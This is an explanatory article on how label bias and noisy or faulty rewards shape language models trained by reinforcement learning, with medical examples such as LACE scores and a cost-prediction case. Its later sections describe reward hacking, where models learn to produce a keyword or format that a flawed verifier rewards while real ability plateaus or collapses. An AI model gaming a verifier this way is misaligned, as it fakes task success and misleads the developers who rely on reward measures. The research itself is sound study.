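# How label bias in reward and evaluation data changes medical language models trained by reinforcement learning

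## How medical labels become training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models that have already learned to write by predicting text. In medicine, the outputs may be answers to exam questions, risk scores calculated from a patient's notes, descriptions of X-rays or advice to patients. The reward is nearly always based on a label, which is an answer or judgment that a person or program previously recorded as correct.

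A reference label is the answer a dataset treats as correct. It can differ from the clinical ground truth, which is the answer a careful physician would give from the same information, and which is sometimes "cannot be determined". When the two differ, training pushes the model towards the reference label. Label bias is labeling error that follows a pattern, so adding more data does not average it out.

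Labels become rewards in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model trains against those predictions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the predicted judgment with an automatic check by a rule, program or model called the verifier, which usually compares the answer with a reference label. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift of attention from RLHF to rule-based rewards after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cites several medical studies that pose closed-ended questions and check the answers. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of clinical agents, attributes RLVR's appeal to a training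 signal that scales without human annotation. This is true of the scoring step, but a person or program still has to produce the reference labels.

### One question, from label to changed model

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) work through an example using the LACE score for hospital readmission, which adds up points for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency visits in the last six months. A 72-year-old man arrives at the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stays in hospital for four days. He has diabetes, which puts him at 2 on a standard comorbidity index, and he has visited the emergency department twice in the last five months. The rule gives 4 points for the stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for comorbidity and 2 for the visits, so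 the label is 11.

In training, the model reads the note and the question and writes several answers, each with its reasoning. At this stage the model is called the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over answers, and each sampled answer is called a rollout. Ye and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 256 questions per batch, or 2,048 answers. Their verifier extracts the final number and awards 0.1 for a readable format and 0.9 for a number within 5% of the reference label, with no reward for the reasoning itself.

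Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then compares the rollouts with one another. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. For rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

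where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose five of the eight rollouts answer 11, two leave out the emergency visits and answer 9, and one answers 8. If we ignore the format points, a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each answer of 11 has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and the other three each have −1.29.

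If the program that computed the label had skipped the emergency visits and recorded 9, the same eight rollouts would receive different rewards. Two would match the label, the mean reward would fall to 0.25, and the standard deviation would be 0.433. The advantage would become positive for rollouts that answered 9 and negative for those that answered 11.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage if the label is 11 | Advantage if the label is 9 | Advantage if the label is 40 |
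|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

The update raises or lowers the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout in proportion to that rollout's advantage. With the label at 9, the whole line of reasoning that skipped the visits becomes more likely, along with the digit at the end of it. The rarer the rewarded answer, the harder each instance of it pushes: +1.73 here, against +0.77 for the common answer under the correct label. A penalty on drifting away from a reference copy of the model holds the change back somewhat. (Ye and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which alters the sizes in the table and none of the signs.)

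In the last column, the label of 40 matches no rollout, so all eight rewards are equal. *RePO* (2025) points out that the advantages in any such group are zero, which means the question contributes no signal. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *inactive* noisy labels, which the policy cannot produce and which waste computation, from *active* ones, which are wrong answers that the policy sometimes produces and that training reinforces. An absurd label in a medical dataset is therefore fairly harmless, while a plausible one, the sort a reviewer would let through, can change the model.

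### Three kinds of error

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts faulty rewards by whether the error lies in the reference answer or in the check that compares answers with it. To predict what a model will learn, it helps to look instead at how the errors relate to each other.

**Random noise on each reward.** Suppose a verifier flips one score in ten at random, whatever the question. An answer of 11 to the LACE question then earns the reward 90% of the time, and an answer of 9 earns it 10% of the time. In any single group of eight, 9 may score better than 11. Over many groups, 11 still earns more reward on average, because the noise shrinks the gap between the two rates from 1 to 0.8 (statisticians call this gap Youden's J) but doesn't reverse it. Learning is slower and less steady, but training still moves the model toward 11.

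**A fixed wrong label on one question.** Suppose instead that somebody mistyped this man's label as 9, and that every other LACE label is right. Repeated training doesn't correct the error, because the answer 11 is marked wrong on every pass through the data. The model may well learn to answer 9 for this man. But the other LACE questions reward counting the visits, and they train the same parameters.

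Yang and colleagues observed this carry-over in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with wrong labels on half the problems, and tracked how often its majority answer was truly correct. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on the correctly labelled and the mislabelled problems; only later did the mislabelled ones fall behind. Their theoretical account gives a threshold for the share of wrong labels,

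$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled questions and $\gamma$ measures how far an update on a clean question also helps on a mislabelled one. Below the threshold, and given enough rollouts, the correct answer keeps gaining on the wrong label. If the advantages were equal and updates carried over at half strength, the threshold would be one third. The result assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong one, which is a reasonable assumption for a competent model on ordinary questions and a doubtful one on hard questions.

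**An error shared by many questions.** Finally, suppose the program that computes the labels skips emergency visits for every patient. Patients who had such visits get labels that are too low, and patients who had none get labels that fit the faulty rule and the true one equally well. As a result, no LACE question in the dataset rewards counting the visits over skipping them. Learning still carries over between questions, which protected the model from an isolated typing error but reinforces this one, because an update on one patient makes the model more likely to omit the visits for the next.

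Only an error pattern shared across labels teaches the model a rule that it can apply to new patients. Random flips have no pattern to learn, and a single mistyped label teaches something about only one note, which no future patient will have. A rule such as "leave out the emergency visits" can be applied to any chart. Ye and colleagues found a scripted error of this type in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of clinical calculations, where the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow when language models write the labels or assign the rewards, because their errors can be systematic and not purely random.

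A model can learn a label bias through reinforcement learning only if it produces the biased answer at least occasionally, so that there is something to reinforce, and if the pattern is visible in its input. If one clinic's labels are wrong and nothing in the notes identifies the clinic, the model can't distinguish the cases where the faulty rule applies, and the errors behave more like noise.

### Where labels enter

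Labels enter training most obviously through the reward. Ye and colleagues include the reference label as a term in their reward formula, so replacing one set of labels with another changes only the objective. But even a correct label covers only the final answer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained models to question simulated patients before choosing an action. They found that rewarding only the outcome often raised the average reward while the models committed too early or failed on rare high-risk cases. They argue that a verifiable reward makes the training signal measurable but does not by itself make the behaviour clinically appropriate.

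Labels also enter through the data used to train a reward model. Murphy and Saenz note that communication, the expression of uncertainty and trade-offs that depend on a patient's preferences may all need human judgment. For these, the label records that a rater judged one answer better than another. If the raters share a preference, say for long answers, the reward model can learn it and apply it to rollouts that no rater saw. An error in an answer key could also reach the policy through a reward model. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, ran GRPO with a reward model whose training data came from rule-based checks of correctness. Murphy and Saenz warn that a language model used as a grader, with or without a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), may introduce its own preferences or biases.

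Labels also affect which checkpoint developers keep. A training run saves copies of the model as it goes, and developers use labeled data to choose the best one. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) defines its objective as the performance of the best checkpoint over all rounds of training. One method that Murphy and Saenz tested had its strongest result on high-risk patients at step 40, a checkpoint they selected on held-out data, but the advantage had gone by the end of training. The held-out set contained two high-risk cases. Their simulator gives exact answers, but with labels from hospital records, an error in one of two such cases could change which checkpoint is kept.

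The labels in the final test often come from the same pipeline as the training labels. A model that has learned to skip the emergency visits answers 9, which matches the test key, so its measured accuracy goes up. Ye and colleagues observe that developers increasingly reuse benchmarks for model selection and further training. Developers can therefore use one biased set of labels to compute the reward, choose the checkpoint and score the final model, in which case none of the experiment's metrics gets worse as the model learns the bias.

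Bias can be present before the model receives any reward. Murphy and Saenz trained a model on supervised examples (worked cases to imitate) that lacked a rare high-risk action. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably repair the gap, even though the model could still sample the missing action.

### Why medical labels go wrong

Most of the difficulty arises because physicians' time is expensive. A single label may require a doctor to read a chart and exercise judgment, so datasets labelled entirely by physicians tend to be small, and larger ones rely on language models and scripts for part of the work. Ye and colleagues note that physician hours can't be scaled up the way computing hours can. The substitution also changes the kind of error in the labels, since a faulty script repeats the same mistake wherever it runs.

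When Ye and colleagues asked physicians to recompute a set of disputed scores, the physicians repeatedly commented that information was missing. Many clinical notes cover weeks or months of visits, but the question rarely specifies whether the score should be calculated at arrival, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. Sometimes the note lacks a required measurement, so the clinically correct answer is "cannot be determined". If the dataset requires a number anyway, training will reward the model for inventing one.

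Guidelines also change, so a label can depend on which version it follows. Clinicians compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent amount of morphine. For methadone above 60 mg a day, older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied the dose by 12. The current guidance multiplies it by 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. A dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to either 960 or 376 mg of morphine. Ye and colleagues cite guidelines in Maryland and Utah that still appear to reflect the older schedule, so neither number is simply a mistake. Whichever rule a dataset uses will apply to all its methadone questions, and a model trained on the dataset will learn that rule as the answer.

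Experts also disagree, especially about ambiguous cases. Ye and colleagues had one physician review each disputed case, and they acknowledge that this design cannot capture differences between physicians. They suggest that for some scores the truth might be better described as a distribution of answers than as a single value. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that a diagnosis in routine records may depend on a clinician's judgment, local resources or a patient's access to care, so differences between groups in labels taken from those records may not reflect differences in disease.

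### The cost-prediction case of 2019

That last weakness made "label bias" a familiar term in health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines the term as the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal prediction target, a narrower sense than the one used here. Its example, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also treats as the well-known case, comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. In that paper, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program read a year of insurance claims, with race excluded, and predicted the patient's medical costs for the following year as a proxy for medical need. It was neither a language model nor trained by reinforcement learning.

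The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 conditions against 3.8). This gap arose because the label was cost. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care, so a score that predicted cost accurately would underestimate their relative need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

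The program looked fine when checked against its own label, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs. The researchers found the fault only when they used a separate measure of health. Working with the manufacturer, they kept the model and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal risk scores then fell by 84%.

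## Random errors in answer keys

The cost label biased the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied because its errors followed a pattern. Answer keys also contain random errors, such as typing mistakes and lapses of attention, and researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how much harm these do. Some groups trained models on rewards that were 40% wrong, or entirely random, and test scores rose nearly as much as with correct rewards. Another group repeated one of those experiments with more carefully checked labels and found that scores were substantially lower than with correct rewards. Most of this work uses mathematics and programming problems, where researchers can check the true answer and set the error rate.

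### A model of noisy rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues made the theoretical case for tolerance in *Rate or Fate?*. They sort the possible answers to a question into good and bad ones and describe the verifier by two error rates. The false-negative rate, $\delta_{FN}$, is the probability that a good answer earns 0. The false-positive rate, $\delta_{FP}$, is the probability that a bad answer earns 1. Youden's J is the difference between how often good answers earn the reward (the true-positive rate, TPR) and how often bad ones do (the false-positive rate, FPR):

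$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If bad answers earn the reward more often than good ones, J is negative.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer. The average reward is then

$$q = (1-\delta_{FN})(1-p) + \delta_{FP}\,p = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$$

and because every reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Under GRPO, a good answer then has an expected advantage of $Jp/\sigma$, a bad one has $-J(1-p)/\sigma$, and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

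Training does not change $p$ directly. It changes an underlying score $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The update moves $z$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the gap, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate $\eta$, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines which way $p$ moves. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, $p$ drifts only through random sampling. A policy that never produces a good answer does not change under any verifier, because there are no good answers to reinforce.

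Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that it slows learning but leads to the same end. They estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their equation, however, implies a greater slowdown near the end of training. With both error rates at 25%, which gives J = 0.5, learning runs at half the clean speed when half the answers are bad, but at about a quarter of it when only 5% are. Clean rewards hardly vary once nearly every answer is right, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the few remaining differences. Noisy rewards keep varying, so this magnification is lost. In the long run, the share of bad answers falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only to $1/t$ if it makes some. A training run of ordinary length could easily end while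 the model trained on noisy rewards is still behind.

The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting away from the reference model. With a penalty, the reward pushes $p$ down and the penalty pulls it back, so the value of $J$ affects where $p$ settles. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noisy rewards then lead to a strictly lower final accuracy than clean ones, by an amount that depends on the weight of the penalty. By their formula, a model that starts at 50% accuracy and trains with a weight of 1 reaches practically 100% with clean rewards, but only about 82% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. At a weight of 0.1, the two final accuracies are almost identical.

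### The code-generation test

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, with eight rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped individual pass/fail results at random to reach a chosen pair of error rates. They repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

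| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is unmistakable. A verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss all but wiped out the model's ability to solve the problems. (Part of that collapse may have another cause, since failing models can write longer answers, and an answer cut off at the length limit earns nothing.)

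The kind of error also matters. In the two runs at J = 0.3, the model did better when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs than when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. The equation predicts that false positives will do more damage early in training on hard problems. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the gap $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. The long-run rates favour a verifier without false negatives, but training never got near the long run.

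The test gives much weaker support to "rate, not fate". After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still improving but still behind the clean ones, and the authors take no position on where they would have ended up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* examined whether more computing closes the gap, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study injected false positives and false negatives, then increased the number of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean runs persisted even with substantially more computing. Extra rollouts are an imperfect stand-in for longer training, because in the equation they only reduce the random scatter around the trend.

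### Evidence that models tolerate wrong rewards

The best-known evidence for robustness comes from two papers of mid-2025. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from a set of 57,000. They reversed the reward for a random share of the questions, so that wrong rollouts earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. With no reversals, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards made little difference to the final accuracy. With 40% reversed, accuracy still reached 72.02%, and training collapsed only at 50%. Youden's J explains this threshold, because it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when 40% of rewards are reversed and zero when half are.

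This design was less harmful to the model than a faulty answer key would be. Lv and colleagues report the first 150 steps, at 128 questions a step, or at most 19,200 questions. That is far less than one pass through the data, so the model was probably never trained on the same reversed question twice. Reversing the reward also favours all wrong answers equally, whereas an error in an answer key rewards one particular wrong answer on every pass.

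A second experiment in the same paper helps explain the large gains. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the climb from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. The authors conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining (its earlier training on text) and that reinforcement learning mainly drew out this ability. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with weaker mathematical skills, tolerated the noise poorly.

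They found a similar but limited tolerance for errors in learned reward models on open-ended questions. Training against an 85% accurate reward model gave a net win rate only 4% higher than training against a 75% accurate one. At 65% accuracy the results were clearly worse.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the correct signal entirely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4% on MATH-500, with a series of ever less informative rewards:

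| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer as the label | +27.1 |
| Only wrong labels | +24.1 |
| A coin toss for each rollout | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | +13.8 |

Each wrong label was the model's most common answer to a training question, and questions were kept only if a checker marked that answer wrong.

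Coin-toss rewards have J = 0, so they should teach the model nothing. Shao and colleagues trace their effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that ignores any increase in a token's probability beyond a set ratio. If the ratio is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 in one update. A token at 0.85 has a cap of 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down about equally often, but the cap restrains only the rare ones, so the model's common habits become more common. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping hardly matters when updates are small. At J = 0, however, the main term in their equation is zero, so it no longer outweighs the small effect of clipping.

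Qwen2.5-Math-7B's common habit of working through problems by writing Python code was useful, even though the model cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, and in the 2026 revision of their abstract they warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

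Other researchers doubt that even the Qwen gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning the model had already seen test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a competition for school students, are compatible with this explanation. On the 2024 problems, wrong labels and random rewards each added about 10 points. On the 2025 problems, which came out after all the models, the rewards other than correct labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

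Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that tolerance depends on how well a model's existing abilities suit the task, whether or not its training data included the test. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that would let spurious rewards help without contamination. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform the original model with a better prompt. Some of the measured improvement may appear only because a poor prompt made the starting score too low.

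### How many of the wrong labels were wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. They read 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the labels by program and by language model, and checked samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of labels they found to be correct, which left 12,769 problems.

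Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on the remaining wrong labels than after training on clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. Shao and colleagues had reported a gap of 5 points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang also trained a model that was rewarded just for putting an answer in a box, and it did at least as well as the model trained on wrong labels. Any improvement from training on wrong labels could therefore have come from learning the answer format.

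Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong labels grew, from a loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and the researchers found no threshold below which wrong labels were harmless. The model trained only on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. Zhu and Kang describe the process as a confirmation bias loop. The wrong labels were the mistakes the model already made most often, so it could match them easily. Its answers became less varied, but its average reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, so the reward curve alone would have made training look unusually successful.

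The same thing can happen with less capable models even when the reward is high. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers sampled 96 answers to each question and used the most common wrong answer as the label. Llama models reached high rewards but did poorly on new problems, while Qwen models generalised even when almost all the labels were corrupted. The Qwen result needs some caution because an automatic verifier decided which answers were wrong, as it had for Shao and colleagues, so some of the "corrupted" labels may again have been right.

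Zhu and Kang studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-English questions into database queries. One author proposed corrections to a sample of 600 training items and another verified them. In total, 372 items (62%) needed correcting. Models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original items than when trained on the corrected ones. They were tested on a version of BIRD in which an outside company had already fixed 161 of 498 items. This is the most realistic evidence in the dispute, but it does not isolate random error. Annotators may well misread similar ambiguous questions in the same way, and these systematic errors could account for part of the loss.

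### Wrong labels that the model can produce

Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if the policy sometimes produces it and inactive if it does not. In practice, whether a label is active depends on the number of rollouts. With eight per question, an answer that the model gives 10% of the time appears in 57% of groups, and an answer that it gives 1% of the time appears in about 8%. The same wrong label can therefore be inactive for most of a run and then affect training on the one pass where a rollout matches it.

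To compare the two types, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was very unlikely to write. They picked each active label from the model's own wrong answers after it had attempted the problem. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with and without a repair method they call online label refinement. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

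| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, refined | Active | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When data were scarce, inactive labels at a 50% error rate did almost as much damage as active ones, presumably because only 400 useful problems remained. With 4,000 problems and the same error rate, the model scored 40.5% with inactive labels and 37.8% with active ones. The difference was larger on tests of general knowledge and science, where the model scored 57.2% with inactive labels and 49.1% with active ones, again at a 50% error rate. At 90%, the model ended up below its starting point with active labels but still well above it with inactive ones.

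One result from Zhu and Kang seems to conflict with this. When they labelled each problem with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, which the model should seldom match, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A likely reason is that no correct labels remained to outweigh the accidental matches. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches the random number, its advantage is +3.87, and training reinforces only these matches.

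Online label refinement uses the early phase of training, when accuracy rises even on mislabelled problems. For every question, Yang and colleagues record the model's most common answer on each pass and the share of rollouts that give it. After a few passes, they replace the label with the current most common answer if that share is rising fast enough and the same answer has been the most common on more passes than any other. Suppose someone mistyped the heart-failure patient's LACE score as 9, and 11 is the most common answer on five successive passes, with 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 of the eight rollouts. Its share grows by 0.0875 per pass, which is above the threshold of 0.05 that worked best for them, so 11 becomes the new label.

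Across all noise levels, refinement added an average of 3.6 points on the mathematics tests with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. In the run with half the labels actively wrong, more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. However, the method relies on the model's growing confidence, which is an unreliable sign of correctness when the model is converging on a mistake. A model that increasingly leaves out the emergency visits would meet both conditions, and refinement would then replace a correct label with the model's error.

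### Correcting rewards from estimated error rates

Another approach leaves the labels alone and adjusts the rewards. If the two error rates are known, the corrected reward

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta_{FP}}{1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}}$$

is right on average. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong one averages 0.

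Ordinary GRPO undoes this correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under clean rewards. They estimate the error rates on 20% of the training data, which they set aside as a calibration set with known answers. Their largest gain with a real reward model was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 52.52% to 59.21%.

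Some of the paper's smaller gains are hard to interpret. One version of the correction should cancel out, which by the paper's own algebra makes its update the same as in uncorrected training. It scored 72.82%, while uncorrected training scored 76.47%. The difference of 3.65 points presumably comes from chance variation between runs, and several of the reported improvements are smaller than that.

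Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, develop a similar correction for rule-based checkers, which may reject 12/36 because the key has 1/3. They also propose a second form that corrects the policy update, and they report that models learn faster with it and that training stays stable under heavier noise. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they have a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

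These corrections suit a verifier that errs at the same rate on every question. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates differ between questions in their theory, but in their experiments they estimate one pair of rates for the whole dataset. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, a single pair only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, because the subtracted term cancels against the group mean. This restores the strength of a weakened signal, but a wrong answer that scored above its group's average still does so, by a wider margin. Separate rates for each question would not correct for a wrong key either, since correct answers to that question never earn the reward and J is zero or negative, which the method rules out. Estimating those rates would also require the correct answer to each question, and a developer who had the answers could correct the key instead.

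Zhu and Kang tested the second form of Cai and colleagues' correction under favourable conditions, supplying it with the true error rate. When half the mathematics labels were wrong, neither this method nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. On the original BIRD items, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on clean labels, and one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

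### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Shao and colleagues mainly measured how much a model improved on its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of a model trained on clean labels. A model can improve and still fall short, especially if it starts with mathematical ability that its answers don't show. Rewards that only encourage boxed answers, careful phrasing or writing code then produce a large gain, and label errors hardly reduce it. When a model lacks such hidden ability, either in general or for a particular task, the information has to come from the labels, which would explain why Llama and OLMo did so much worse with the same training.

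The remaining difference is whether the errors persist. Rad and colleagues drew a new error for each rollout, and Lv and colleagues reversed rewards on questions that the model probably saw only once. Under those conditions, errors average out as long as J stays above zero. An error in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question is repeated, and only what the model learns from correctly labelled questions counteracts it. Averaging over a whole dataset hides this, because a key that is 90% right has a J well above zero overall even though the other 10% of its questions train the model towards wrong answers.

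Medical training sets tend to have the features that make label errors more harmful. They are often small enough for a model to see each question many times, and their errors are often plausible answers that a model might give on its own. In both respects they are more like the 800 problems used by Yang and colleagues than the thousands of problems that a model saw only once, where 40% of the rewards could be wrong with little harm.

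## Systematic errors in automatic checkers

A wrong entry in an answer key misleads the model on one question, but a fault in the verifier can affect every question. If the fault depends on a feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, the model can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults of this kind to an otherwise perfect verifier. Some only slowed learning, while others stopped it early or left the model almost unable to do the task.

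### The experiment

The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited problems of this kind with exact answers, so the researchers always knew whether a rollout was right. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 questions with four rollouts each, and no question appeared twice. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect verifier.

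Egashira and colleagues tracked two average rewards during training. The algorithm maximises the verifier reward, which comes from the faulty verifier. The oracle reward is what the perfect verifier would have given the same answers, and it measures real ability.

In some runs the verifier made random errors, rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones at a rate of 20% or 50%. In others it made systematic ones:

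- **Format:** it rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas or, in a separate run, those that lacked it.
- **Language:** it rejected correct answers written in English.
- **Closeness:** it accepted wrong answers within 10%, or within 100%, of the true value.
- **Keyword:** it accepted any answer that contained a chosen word.

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the checker faults that cause them.

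### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues sort the harmful outcomes into three types. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off below the level of clean training. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to nearly zero. The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved on a single attempt after training.

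| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
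| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |
| *Model before training* | 20.6 | 16.2 | |

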